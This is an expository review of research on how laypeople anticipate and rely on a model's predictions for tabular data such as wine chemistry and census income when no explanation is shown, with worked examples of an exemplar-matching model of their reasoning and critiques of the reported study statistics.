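# How people reason about a model's predictions on tabular data when no explanation is given

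## What a person sees when a model's output stands alone

Tabular data has one row for each case and one column for each feature of the case. A row might hold a defendant's record or the chemical properties of a bottle of wine. A predictive model takes a row and returns a label, a score or a number as its output. Designers have introduced such models in medicine, lending, criminal justice and hiring, often to help a person who makes the final decision. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of experiments with human participants, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) treat a prediction without an explanation as the least help a model can offer.

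Explainable AI, a large research field, works on what to show people in addition to a model's prediction. But people also reason about a prediction shown alone. They form some idea of what the model responds to, compare its output with their own guess, and decide whether to follow it. To know what an explanation contributes, we first have to know how well people reason without one.

### One row, several kinds of output

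In *CoAX*, a study of how people interpret AI explanations, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) showed participants measurements of red wines, one wine at a time. One screen listed a wine with a vinegar taint (acetic acid) of 0.38 grams per litre, 10 milligrams per litre of the preservative sulphur dioxide (SO2), a pH of 3.1, sulphates of 0.58 grams per litre and 12 per cent alcohol. A small bar beside each value marked it as low or high. Participants had no other information about the wine.

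The model labelled each wine Type 1 or Type 2. The types stood for quality classes, but the researchers gave them neutral names because a phrase like "low-quality wine" might have influenced the answers.

For the same row, a model could instead give a score, such as "Type 2, 70 per cent", or a numeric prediction, such as "quality 6.1 out of 10". (Both figures are made up; the study's screens showed only the label.) The kind of output limits what a person can do with it. With a label, they can only agree or disagree. A score also shows how strongly the model favours that label, though predictions scored at 70 per cent aren't necessarily right seven times in ten. A numeric prediction allows a compromise, so someone who would have given the wine a 5 can settle on 5.5.

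Researchers face a similar choice when they word the question for participants. Lai and colleagues report that, in experiments about defendants, some researchers ask whether a defendant will reoffend, yes or no, while others ask for a likelihood from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. Lai and colleagues suspect that the finer scale makes a model's output harder to assess and use.

Experimenters draw on a fairly small stock of public tables, and Lai and colleagues criticise the field for choosing tasks by what data happens to be available. Five tables recur:

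- For Wine Quality, Cortez, Cerdeira and colleagues (2009), in *Wine Quality*, paired eleven chemical measurements of each wine with a score between 0 and 10 from sensory tests.
- Adult Income describes people by age, education, marital status and the like, and the question is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, a threshold that inflation has long since made odd.
- Forest Cover Type describes patches of land by features such as elevation and distance to water, and participants judge whether spruce-fir forest covers the patch.
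- COMPAS holds records of American defendants, and the usual question is whether police rearrest a person within two years.
- The New York apartment data covers sales on the Upper West Side between 2013 and 2015, with eight features for each apartment and the selling price as the outcome.

In all of these tasks, a person has to infer the answer from the row, whereas they could recognize a horse in a photograph at sight. Rearrest depends on events after the record ends. People did assign the wine scores, but they had the wine in front of them. Participants in these experiments are mostly laypeople, so they often start at a disadvantage, and a model has a real chance of being more accurate than they are.

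### No model, output alone, output with explanation

Researchers need to compare people in three conditions to isolate the effect of an explanation. With no model, a person sees the wine's five values and judges the wine. With the output alone, the person sees the same values and the label "Type 2". With an explanation, the person also sees why the model predicted Type 2.

For tabular data, an explanation often takes one of two forms. Feature attribution gives each feature a signed contribution, toward the prediction or against it. Feature importance shows how much each feature counted but gives no direction. The example below shows what each might add to the wine above, supposing the model predicted Type 2. The values are the real ones from the screen, but the contributions are invented for illustration.

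| Feature | Value | Attribution (plus = toward Type 2) | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinegar taint | 0.38 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| SO2 | 10 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| pH | 3.1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Sulphates | 0.58 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Alcohol | 12 | +0.8 | 0.8 |

The importance column keeps the positive contributions and sets the negative ones to zero, as Bin Rawshan and colleagues did. This discards quite a lot of information. In the attribution column, pH is the second-largest influence on the prediction and works against Type 2, but in the importance column it looks irrelevant. Participants saw bars instead of numbers, but the bars left out the same information.

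The output-alone condition is easy to leave out of an experiment, and leaving it out is costly. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran all three conditions, with photographs of meals in place of table rows. Participants judged whether the fat content of a plate exceeded a given percentage. They were right 46 per cent of the time with no AI, 68 per cent with a bare recommendation and 74 per cent with a recommendation and an explanation. A comparison of the two extremes would have credited explanations with 28 percentage points, when 22 of them came from the recommendation. (The two groups without explanations had only 18 and 19 members, so the exact split deserves little weight.)

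### Anticipating the model and deciding the case

A person looking at a row can face two different tasks. One is anticipating the model, which means predicting its output and is called forward simulation in the literature. The other is deciding the case, which means judging what is true with the model's prediction in view.

What a model predicts and what is true differ wherever the model is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked participants to guess a model's price for each of a series of New York apartments, then showed them that price and asked them to estimate what the apartment had actually sold for. The eleventh apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The model was a linear formula that added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its price for this odd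 layout was much too high. Someone who understood the model perfectly would have guessed a high price for the model and then estimated a lower sale price.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured each step separately. Write *m* for the model's price, *a* for the actual price, *g* for the participant's guess at the model's price and *e* for the participant's own final estimate. Then:

- |*m* − *g*| is the error in anticipating the model;
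- |*a* − *e*| is the error in deciding the case;
- |*m* − *e*| is how far the participant departs from the model.

A participant who answers *m* to both questions about apartment 11 anticipates the model flawlessly and makes its whole mistake as well.

With two labels the arithmetic is simpler still, since the right answers to the two questions differ exactly on the rows that the model gets wrong. The wine model of Bin Rawshan and colleagues was right on 79 per cent of wines. A participant who could anticipate it without fail, and who took its label for the truth, would therefore misjudge about one wine in five. An infallible wine taster would do no better the other way round, and would fail to anticipate the model on that same fifth. For their Forest Cover Type model, which was 88 per cent accurate, the two answers part on roughly one row in eight. (These are rates for the models' general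 performance, and the few dozen rows that any one participant sees may contain more errors or fewer.)

Evidence about how people predict an AI's output also transfers poorly to how they make decisions with its help. In the meal experiments, participants who had to predict the AI's output preferred explanations that showed similar plates, while those who had to judge the food preferred lists of recognised ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues attribute this reversal to attention, because predicting an AI's output requires people to attend to it, whereas a person making a decision may barely look at it. Six years later, Bin Rawshan and colleagues still chose prediction as their task because they consider understanding a model's predictions a prerequisite for working well with it. They acknowledge a gap between simulating a model's outputs and making better decisions.

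Deciding the case also requires information that anticipating the model's output doesn't. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) defines a decision problem by an uncertain state of the world, a signal correlated with that state, a set of possible actions and a rule for scoring them. For the wine, the state is its true quality class, the signal is the five values together with the model's label, and the actions are the answers "Type 1" and "Type 2". The best action is the one with the highest expected score given the signal. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, the best action is to pick the more probable class.

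A participant who sees only the row and the model's prediction of Type 2 can't work out how probable Type 2 is. They also need to know how often the model is right, either from a stated accuracy or from past cases with their true outcomes. Hullman and colleagues checked 39 studies that had found fault with people's decisions, and only 10 had given participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best response.

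### When the output appears

"Output alone" covers experiments that differ a good deal in when participants see the model's output. In the study by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, participants without explanations guessed the label for each of ten training wines, then saw the model's label as feedback. The test wines came with no label, so the test measured what participants had learned from that feedback. The feedback never included a wine's true class, so participants could learn what the model does but not how often it is right.

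Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave their participants considerably more information than a model's output alone. Participants practised on ten apartments, seeing both the model's predicted price and the actual price of each. In the test that followed, they could see the model's prediction when they made their own estimate. Even those who saw the model as a black box, with its formula hidden, knew how many features it used.

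Experiments that show the output at the moment of decision differ in whether they collect the person's own answer first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of how well people tell good AI advice from bad. Twenty collected an initial answer, then showed the output and allowed a revision. Four showed the output from the start, including some that used both designs. An initial answer lets researchers distinguish people who changed their minds from those who already agreed with the output.

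### Reliance and complementary performance

Reliance means following the model's output. Over-reliance is following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Suppose the model labels the wine above Type 2. A participant over-relies by answering "Type 2" if the wine is really Type 1, and under-relies by answering "Type 1" if it is really Type 2. When the output is a number, people can also move their estimate partway toward it. A common measure of this is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the model's output, divided by the distance between the two.

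These definitions are less clear in practice. Suppose a participant wrongly thinks "Type 2" before seeing the model's output, and the model makes the same mistake. If the participant keeps that answer, the traditional count described by Raees and Papangelis records over-reliance, even though the output changed nothing. A stricter method that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 uses only the rows on which the participant's first answer and the output conflict. It measures how often people switch from a wrong answer to a correct output, and how often they keep a right answer when the output is wrong. Of the 22 studies in the review, ten use the traditional count and ten the stricter one, so two papers that both report "over-reliance" may have counted different things.

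Over-reliance can result from sound reasoning. If a participant knows that the wine model is right 79 per cent of the time but can't tell its good labels from its bad ones, the best policy is to follow every label. That participant will score 79 per cent and will count as over-relying on every wine the model gets wrong. Hullman and colleagues compare this to carrying an umbrella when rain is forecast, which isn't a poor decision just because the day stays dry. The rate of over-reliance measures how often people follow the model's errors, but whether they should have known better depends on the information they had.

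Complementary performance is a higher standard, which requires the person and model together to do better than either does alone. Suppose a task has two possible labels and the model labels 79 of 100 wines correctly. The team gains a correct answer when the person overrules a wrong label and loses one when the person overrules a right label. To beat the model, more than half of the labels the person overrules must be wrong, but only about a fifth of the model's labels are. If the person overruled ten labels at random, they would correct about two and spoil about eight, lowering the team's score to about 73.

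*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, reports that people and AI together often perform worse than one of them alone, with better prospects when people outperform the AI to begin with. According to *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), appropriate reliance, meaning following correct outputs and disregarding wrong ones, leads to complementary performance only under additional conditions.

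In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of legal review, people working with an AI assistant generally outperformed both the assistant and unassisted reviewers. They followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and the gains from its correct advice outweighed the losses from the errors they missed. But legal reviewers have case material to check a recommendation against, and a layperson with five chemical values and the word "Type 2" has much less to go on.

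## How people work out which features a model responds to

People who see a model's labels for a series of past cases can try to work out which columns of the table affect its predictions. Before their larger experiment with training and test cases, Bin Rawshan and colleagues listened to people doing this in a small think-aloud study. They then wrote this reasoning as formulas simple enough to work through by hand.

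### Twenty students thinking aloud

The participants were 20 undergraduates from a local university, with an average age of 23 and a mix of majors. Each spent an hour working through two sessions of ten cases, with five features per case. For every case they guessed the model's label, guessed again with an explanation if the session included one, and then saw the label the model had given. They talked about their reasoning throughout. The researchers wanted laypeople because experts might have answered from prior knowledge instead of learning from the feedback.

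Each participant worked under two of three conditions: no explanation, feature importance and feature attribution. The no-explanation condition never came second, because people could have carried over what they had learned from the explanations. That left four possible orders, two of which started without an explanation. If equal numbers of people followed each order, only about ten participants spent a whole session with the output alone.

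Two of the researchers coded the transcripts phrase by phrase and grouped the phrases into strategies over several rounds, and the third reviewed the result. They found a single strategy among participants without explanations, sensitive-features categorization. A person using it settles on a few features that seem to separate the model's labels, ignores the rest, and judges a new case by how closely it resembles remembered cases on those features.

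One participant, P10, supposed that vinegar taint "has something to do with predicting" the label and added, "I'm ignoring the rest." P3 worked by elimination. The previous wine had a low pH and a low-quality label, and P3 concluded that pH was "not that important". This inference is weak because even if two wines with the same pH get different labels, pH may still affect the prediction, and another feature may explain the difference.

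Both participants also talked about quality, although the screens in the larger experiment showed the labels only as Type 1 and Type 2. They may have brought ideas about wine with them, and vinegar taint is a natural first guess at what makes a wine bad.

These remarks are good evidence that people pick out features, but much weaker evidence for the other half of the strategy, matching a new case to remembered ones. Bin Rawshan and colleagues quote participants who recalled similar earlier cases, but all of them had seen importance explanations. For people who see only the output, the matching is largely an assumption that the researchers took from psychological theory.

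### The strategy as a calculation

The calculation starts by ranking the features. For each feature, take the remembered cases that the model labelled Type 1 and those it labelled Type 2, and compare their averages:

*t* = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the feature's averages in the two groups, s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of cases. A feature gets a high *t* if its averages are far apart and its values vary little within each group. The *t* value stands in for an impression that people form without calculating it, such as that the Type 2 wines tend to be the strong ones.

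Only the *k* features with the highest *t* stay, and the same features apply to every new case. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a sister study of people reading other kinds of explanation, defends a similar assumption by arguing that people tend to apply one set of rules broadly rather than form a new one for each case.

Next comes the comparison with each remembered case. Its similarity to the new case is

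*S* = e^(−α*d* + *A*)

where *d* is the distance between the two cases on the *k* features, α sets how sharply similarity falls with distance, and *A* is the activation of the memory, meaning how readily it comes to mind. Bin Rawshan and colleagues describe *d* as a normalised distance. For a related strategy they write it out as the average squared difference over the *k* features, and the worked example below uses that version.

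Activation fades with time:

*A* = −λ ln(Δ*t*)

Δ*t* is the time since the person stored the case, and the researchers set the decay rate λ to 0.5 for everyone. With that value, e^*A* equals 1/√Δ*t*, so the similarity formula becomes *S* = e^(−α*d*)/√Δ*t*. A wine from four cases ago counts half as much as an equally similar wine from the previous case.

A retrieval threshold ρ removes memories that have faded too far. A case is used only if *A* is at least ρ, which with λ at 0.5 means that Δ*t* is no more than e^(−2ρ). The researchers allowed thresholds between −2.8 and −1.5, so the limit on Δ*t* is between about 270 and 20 units of time, but they don't give the unit. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* measures time in trials in a related memory model. If the unit here is also one trial, a person with a threshold of −1.5 would have forgotten every training case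 well before the end of a session in the larger experiment, where 36 test cases followed the ten training cases.

The chance that the person answers Type 2 is the total similarity of the remembered Type 2 cases divided by the total similarity of all remembered cases.

### Six remembered wines and a new one

Suppose a person has seen the six wines below, in order, with the model's label for each. Wine 1, which appeared in the previous section, and wine 2 come from the study's screens. The other four wines and the label of wine 1 are invented. The last row gives each feature's *t*.

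| Wine | Vinegar taint | SO2 | pH | Sulphates | Alcohol | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 10 | 3.1 | 0.58 | 12.0 | Type 2 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 140 | 3.3 | 0.44 | 9.5 | Type 1 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 60 | 3.4 | 0.78 | 10.8 | Type 2 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 40 | 3.5 | 0.56 | 10.3 | Type 1 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 50 | 3.4 | 0.68 | 11.4 | Type 2 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 30 | 3.4 | 0.50 | 9.9 | Type 1 |
| *t* | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3.6 | |

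The Type 2 wines average 11.4 per cent alcohol and the Type 1 wines 9.9. The variances within the groups are 0.36 and 0.16, so *t* is 1.5/√(0.36/3 + 0.16/3), or 3.6. If *k* is 2, this person keeps alcohol and sulphates and ignores the other features.

A new, seventh wine has 11.1 per cent alcohol, sulphates of 0.64, a pH of 3.3, SO2 of 45 and a vinegar taint of 0.40. Dividing each difference by the feature's range in the study's introductory screen, which was 9.3 to 12.0 for alcohol and 0.5 to 0.85 for sulphates, puts the two kept features on a common scale. Wine 4 differs from the new wine by 0.8 percentage points of alcohol, or 0.30 of the range, and by 0.08 grams of sulphates, or 0.23 of the range. The squares of these fractions are 0.088 and 0.052, which average 0.070. With α at 24, close to the average that the researchers fitted, the results of the six comparisons are as follows.

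| Wine | Label | Distance *d* | e^(−24*d*) | 1/√Δ*t* | Similarity *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Type 2 | 0.070 | 0.185 | 0.41 | 0.076 |
| 2 | Type 1 | 0.339 | 0.0003 | 0.45 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | Type 2 | 0.086 | 0.126 | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| 4 | Type 1 | 0.070 | 0.186 | 0.58 | 0.108 |
| 5 | Type 2 | 0.013 | 0.737 | 0.71 | 0.521 |
| 6 | Type 1 | 0.179 | 0.014 | 1.00 | 0.014 |

The Type 2 wines add up to 0.660 and all six to 0.782, so the person answers Type 2 with a probability of 84 per cent. Most of the Type 2 total comes from wine 5, which to this person is nearly the same as the new wine. Wines 1 and 4 are equally distant from the new wine, but wine 4 counts for more because the person saw it later.

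The probability of Type 2 depends heavily on α. At 40, the top of the range the researchers searched, it rises to 93 per cent because wine 5 far outweighs everything else. At 1, the bottom of the range, it falls to 48 per cent. Distance then hardly matters, and the most recent wine, a Type 1, carries the most weight.

### What happens when an ignored feature matters

Suppose the model marks down any wine with a vinegar taint above 0.8. If the seventh wine's taint rose from 0.40 to 1.00 and its other four values stayed the same, the model would label it Type 1. The person's calculation doesn't include vinegar taint, so they would still answer Type 2 with a probability of 84 per cent, and would probably be wrong.

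The person had no particular reason to watch vinegar taint, because it never exceeded 0.50 in the six wines and so they had not seen it lower the model's prediction. A feature can look irrelevant simply because it hasn't yet taken a value at which it affects the prediction, and this can easily happen with only ten training cases.

Feedback only partly corrects the mistake. Once the person stores the vinegary wine as a Type 1, the *t* for vinegar taint rises from 0.1 to 0.85, just above SO2 at 0.80. The values for alcohol and sulphates fall to 2.5 and 2.0 but are still the highest. Someone who keeps three features will therefore start to attend to vinegar taint, while someone who keeps two will still ignore it.

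The correction can also cause a new mistake for the person who keeps only two features, alcohol and sulphates. Suppose the next wine is the ordinary version of the seventh, with a vinegar taint of 0.40. The person remembers that the model labelled the seventh wine Type 1, but not the vinegar taint that made it an exception, so the two wines seem identical. The probability of correctly answering Type 2 drops from 84 to 33 per cent, and the person now gets an easy wine wrong.

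The ranking formula has another flaw, which more cases wouldn't fix. It compares averages, so it can miss a feature when the model treats high and low values alike. If the model rejects wines with a pH of 3.0 or 3.6 and accepts those at 3.3, the two groups can have the same average pH, which makes *t* zero.

The ranking formula also misses features that matter only in combination. Suppose a model gives Type 2 to wines that are high in both alcohol and sulphates or low in both, and Type 1 to wines that are high in one and low in the other. If all four combinations are equally common, each feature has the same average in both groups, so a person using the formula would discard the two features that decide the label. People can learn categories of this kind. In a 1961 experiment, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had people sort eight figures that varied in shape, colour and size, and one of the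 six sorting schemes depended on two features in this way. The ranking formula therefore can't fully explain how people choose what to attend to, though it may be a fair approximation with ten wines and five features.

### Where the formulas come from

The matching part comes from the psychologist Robert Nosofsky's 1986 Generalized Context Model, in which people store individual examples of a category and classify a new item by its summed similarity to them. The final step of the wine calculation, dividing one label's similarity by the total, is also Nosofsky's. The exponential decline with distance is also an old idea. Roger Shepard argued in 1987 that the tendency to treat two things alike falls off in a regular way with their distance in the mind.

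Attention is central to the theory. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization* (1989), Nosofsky used people's mix-ups among 16 figures to map how similar the figures seemed to them. He used the map to predict accurately how people sorted the same figures in four category tasks, but he had to assume that people shift their attention from task to task, which changes the effective similarity between figures. Exemplar theorists who returned to the six schemes of 1961 also needed selective attention to explain which ones people found hard.

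Bin Rawshan and colleagues simplify Nosofsky's theory, in which a feature can receive any share of attention. A person might give alcohol 60 per cent, sulphates 30 and pH 10. In the wine calculation, each feature is either included or ignored, and the included features count equally. In the CoAX formulas, the remembered cases also determine, through *t*, which features are included.

The evidence for exemplar theory comes mostly from simple material. *Models of Categorization*, Wills's review of the field's formal theories, concentrates on adults sorting abstract visual forms where prior knowledge is unlikely to help much. Wine chemistry data with the labels Type 1 and Type 2 reproduces those conditions reasonably well, but a table of people's ages, marriages and incomes does so less well because people already have views about those subjects.

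The memory part comes from instance-based learning, a theory of how people make decisions from experience. Gonzalez and Dutt (2011), in *Instance-Based Learning*, applied it to choices between two options with uncertain payoffs. Some participants could sample the options freely before making a choice that counted, while for others every choice counted. Gonzalez and Dutt argued that the same memory processes underlie both situations, and a single model captured people's choices in both. Critics replied in 2012 that part of the argument rested on averages over many people, and that individuals who sampled freely didn't gradually stop exploring as the averages suggested. This dispute was about how people search for information. Participants in the wine study didn't choose which wines they saw, so the dispute mostly doesn't affect the borrowed memory equations.

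In the full theory, a memory's activation is higher the more often and the more recently it has been used, and it includes random noise. Each use adds a term to a sum inside a logarithm. A participant sees each wine once, so the sum has one term and its logarithm reduces to −λ ln(Δ*t*). Bin Rawshan and colleagues leave out the noise.

The two theories can make the same prediction. In *SpeedyIBL* (2021), a paper on software for instance-based learning models, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez calculate the chance of retrieving a memory from its activation relative to that of its competitors, using an exponential formula called a softmax. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* first adds activation and similarity into a single match score. If we take *A* − α*d* as the match score and set the softmax's scale to 1, the chance of retrieving a given wine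 is its *S* divided by the sum of all the *S* values. Instance-based learning then averages the remembered outcomes, weighted by those chances. If Type 2 is coded as 1 and Type 1 as 0, this average equals Nosofsky's share of summed similarity.

### Rules, exceptions and sums

A person who says that alcohol matters and pH doesn't could be matching wines to remembered wines, but research on category learning offers at least three alternatives: a rule about a single feature, a rule with remembered exceptions, and a weighted sum of cues. All three can account for the six wines above. To tell them apart from matching, we need test wines for which they would give different answers than matching would.

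| Rival | Test wine | Matching on alcohol and sulphates | Rival's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-feature rule | Alcohol 10.7, sulphates 0.50 | Type 1 (96%) | Type 2 |
| Rule with exceptions | Alcohol 11.1, sulphates 0.64, vinegar taint 0.40, shown after the vinegary wine | Type 1 (67%) | Type 2 |
| Weighted sum | Alcohol 12.0, sulphates 0.36 | Type 2 (94%) | Type 1 |

"Above 10.5 per cent alcohol means Type 2" sorts all six wines correctly. In the hypothesis theories of the 1960s and 1970s, learners try out candidate rules like this one and revise them in the light of feedback. P10's remark about vinegar taint sounds rather like such a hypothesis. The first test wine just clears the cut-off, so the rule gives Type 2, but its sulphates are typical of a Type 1 wine and its closest matches are wines 4 and 6. (A cut-off of 0.57 for sulphates would sort the six equally well. To catch someone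 using that rule, we would need a wine with sulphates just above the cut-off and little alcohol.)

The contrast nearly disappears when *k* is 1. A person who matches on alcohol alone would call the first test wine Type 2 with a probability of 57 per cent, whereas the rule gives a definite answer. But people don't remember cut-offs perfectly. In the sister study, where some participants had seen the model's behaviour drawn as a decision tree, Rawshan and colleagues quote one who compared a value with 0.56 when the right threshold was 0.72. A person whose remembered cut-off varies will also give mixed answers for values close to it, so their choices alone would look much like those of someone matching on one feature.

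Someone who uses a rule with exceptions keeps the alcohol rule and remembers the vinegary Type 1 wine as a special case, along with its high vinegar taint. The ordinary wine that follows doesn't fit the exception, so they apply the rule and answer Type 2. The person matching on two features can't tell the two wines apart and leans toward Type 1. But this test wouldn't distinguish someone who uses a rule with exceptions from someone who matches on three features, since the latter would have started paying attention to vinegar taint.

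With a weighted sum, strength on one feature can make up for weakness on another. If alcohol and sulphates are each scored by their position in the range, with 0 at the low end and 1 at the high end, and the two scores are added, the Type 2 wines total between 1.23 and 1.36 and the Type 1 wines between −0.10 and 0.54. A person who puts the cut-off halfway between the two groups, at about 0.89, gets all six right. The third test wine scores 1.00 for alcohol and −0.40 for its very low sulphates, a total of 0.60, so this person would answer Type 1. A person who uses matching would pick wine 1 as the closest neighbour, which has the same alcohol, and answer Type 2. But a person who used a weighted sum and gave alcohol more weight might also answer Type 2, so a single wine of this kind rules out only some ways of weighting.

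The third test wine also shows that the matching formula can give a high probability when nothing in memory closely resembles the wine. The best match has a similarity of 0.004, compared with 0.52 in the first example. The formula still gives Type 2 a probability of 94 per cent, because it compares the similarities only with each other. A person judging the same wine might well feel that they were guessing.

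Older research on human judgment doesn't settle which of these methods people use. Rawshan and colleagues cite work in which adding up cues performed well against informal rules, even when every cue had the same weight. Other work found that short explicit rules can rival statistical regression when time or information is scarce. These findings concern how well each method performs, and people may use a method that performs badly.

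The CoAX data also don't settle whether people who see no explanations use sensitive-features categorization. The other three reasoning strategies in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' set require importance scores, which these participants never saw, so the only alternative strategy was random guessing. The researchers also compared their formulas with general machine-learning methods, including a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour program, which matched people's answers somewhat less closely. But a computer-trained decision tree is a poor model of how a student reasons from a hunch about a feature such as alcohol.

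### About three features out of five

Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted the formulas to the participants in their larger experiment, one session at a time. For sensitive-features categorization, the average *k* was 2.9, suggesting that the typical participant attended to about three of the five features. The average α was 24.2, and the average retrieval threshold was −2.34. If time is measured in trials, a case can be recalled for about 107 trials at that threshold, which is longer than a whole session. The researchers report one set of averages for the strategy, combining people who had only the output with people who had explanations but disregarded them.

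The standard deviations printed beside these averages are too large for the search ranges described. They searched for *k* among the whole numbers from 1 to 4. With a mean of 2.948, the standard deviation can be at most √((4 − 2.948)(2.948 − 1)), or 1.43, which happens when every value is either 1 or 4. The printed figure is 1.578. For α, which could range from 1 to 40, the maximum is about 19 and the printed figure is 31.7. For the threshold, the maximum is 0.62 and the printed figure is 1.304. Either the search ranges or the standard deviations are misreported. The averages may still be correct, but it would be unwise to rely on the difference between 2.9 features and, say, 2.5.

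The search also stopped at four features, so no participant could be fitted as using all five, however carefully they had studied every row. The fitted *k* is therefore not evidence that people leave features out, and we have to rely on the students' own words for that. Each fit also estimated three quantities, α, *k* and ρ, from only 18 two-way answers, and quite different combinations of them can produce the same answers.

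Bin Rawshan and colleagues simulated participants with different settings and found no consistent relation between the number of features attended to and accuracy in predicting the model's output. Accuracy improved, however, with a higher α and with better memory. This suggests that a person may gain more from remembering a few past cases clearly than from attending to another feature.

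## How well people anticipate a model from its outputs

Matching new cases to remembered ones should work well when a model's labels depend on two or three columns and poorly when they depend on more. Bin Rawshan and colleagues ran a larger online experiment to measure how often people predict the model's label correctly. Some participants never saw an explanation.

### Ten cases with feedback, then 36 without

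The researchers recruited 335 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and turned away another 165 who failed questions about how to read the screens. Each participant worked on one table (Wine Quality, Adult Income or Forest Cover Type) with five features per case, and saw either one type of explanation or none throughout.

In each of two sessions, participants learned from ten training cases with feedback and then labelled 36 test cases without it. Each person therefore gave 72 test answers after getting feedback on at most 20 cases.

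For every participant who saw only the model's outputs, the researchers assigned four to feature importance and two to feature attribution, because the students in the think-aloud study had used more strategies with importance scores. At that ratio, about 48 of the 335 participants saw no explanation, or about 16 for each table.

### Between 58 and 68 per cent

These participants matched the model's label on 68.4 per cent of test cases for Adult Income, 61.3 per cent for Wine Quality and 58.0 per cent for Forest Cover Type. That is about 25, 22 and 21 correct answers out of 36, whereas flipping a coin would average 18.

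Sixteen people give about 1,150 answers per table. If the answers were independent, each percentage would have a margin of error of about three points. But some people are better at the task than others, so the real margin is wider. The Forest Cover result is probably above 50 per cent, though we can't say by how much.

Random guessing would match the model about half the time, but always choosing the more common label can do better. Bin Rawshan and colleagues don't report how often the model gave each label in the test. In the full Adult Income table, about three in four people earn $50,000 or less. If the test cases had a similar mix, a participant who always chose the more common label would probably have matched the model about 75 per cent of the time, compared with the 68.4 per cent that participants achieved. In their sister study, the researchers chose cases so that each label came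 up half the time. They may have done the same here, in which case 50 per cent is the right comparison.

That sister study also provides the closest recent measurement of the same ability. Its 340 participants predicted a model's labels for 40 wines or mushrooms, with six features each, and got feedback after every case. They saw an explanation on some trials but not on others. On the trials without one, people whose explanations were decision trees were right 63.9 per cent of the time for both wines and mushrooms. For wines, people whose explanations listed a weight for each feature were right 72.3 per cent of the time. These scores don't isolate what people learn from outputs, since everyone had seen explanations on other trials. Even with that help and four times as much feedback per session, people got more than a quarter of the model's labels wrong.

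Other recent work doesn't include a group without explanations for comparison. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants learned to predict an AI's labels for time-series plots over 20 training trials and then took a 20-trial test, but all four groups saw explanations.

### An older test that balanced the model's errors

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) measured how well people anticipate a model from its outputs on the Adult Income dataset. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and they worked on income records, film reviews or both. The income model was a neural network that was right on 83 per cent of records.

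Participants took two kinds of test. In the forward test, they studied 16 records, each with the person's true income class and the model's prediction. They then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new records without looking back at the examples. In the counterfactual test, they saw a record with its true class and the model's prediction, then predicted the model's output after a few values changed.

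In the first round of each test, which had no explanations, participants answered 70.7 per cent of the income questions correctly (95 per cent confidence interval about 64 to 78). This figure combines the forward and counterfactual tests. Hase and Bansal also report separate scores of 69.7 per cent for the forward test and 63.1 for the counterfactual test, but those include film reviews, which participants found harder than income records. If the advantages of income records and of the forward test add up, participants would correctly anticipate the model on roughly 74 per cent of new income records. This estimate is rough because the published scores don't show whether the advantages add up.

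The researchers split the test cases equally among correct "high income" predictions, incorrect "high income" predictions, correct "low income" predictions and incorrect "low income" predictions. Always giving the same label would therefore score 50 per cent. So would giving each person's true income class, because the model was wrong on half the cases.

General expectations about money could still help participants anticipate the model. Suppose a married man with a degree and a long career earns very little. A model trained on census records may well predict a high income for him, and so may a participant who has never seen the model. Both would be wrong, but the participant would have anticipated the model correctly. Balancing the errors removes the advantage of knowing people's true incomes, but participants can still benefit from expectations that match the model's predictions.

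Bin Rawshan and colleagues later found 68.4 per cent for Adult Income, which lies within Hase and Bansal's interval. This is weak confirmation, because the later participants were online workers with ten examples per session instead of students with 16, and the mix of labels is unknown. Some of the students said they had trouble remembering what they had learned by the time they had to make predictions, which is consistent with the importance of memory in the CoAX formulas.

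### Does one strategy explain the answers?

Bin Rawshan and colleagues found that participants without explanations used only sensitive-features categorization, in which people match wines to wines they remember. But the only alternative considered was random guessing, so the fitting procedure would have classed someone who relied on an alcohol cut-off as either matching or guessing.

Random guessing was the best fit for 14.2 per cent of participants across the whole experiment, and the share barely changed between the two sessions. The researchers included this category to catch people who weren't making an effort, and they excluded everyone in it when they compared strategies. But people who reasoned in a way the formulas don't cover, or who changed their approach partway through, could also have ended up in it.

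The 14.2 per cent includes people who had explanations, and the share among those who saw only outputs may differ. If that share was also 14.2 per cent, and the guessers scored 50 per cent, everyone else in the group averaged about 71 per cent on Adult Income, 63 per cent on Wine Quality and 59 per cent on Forest Cover Type. Guessing at that rate would therefore explain only a small part of the low scores.

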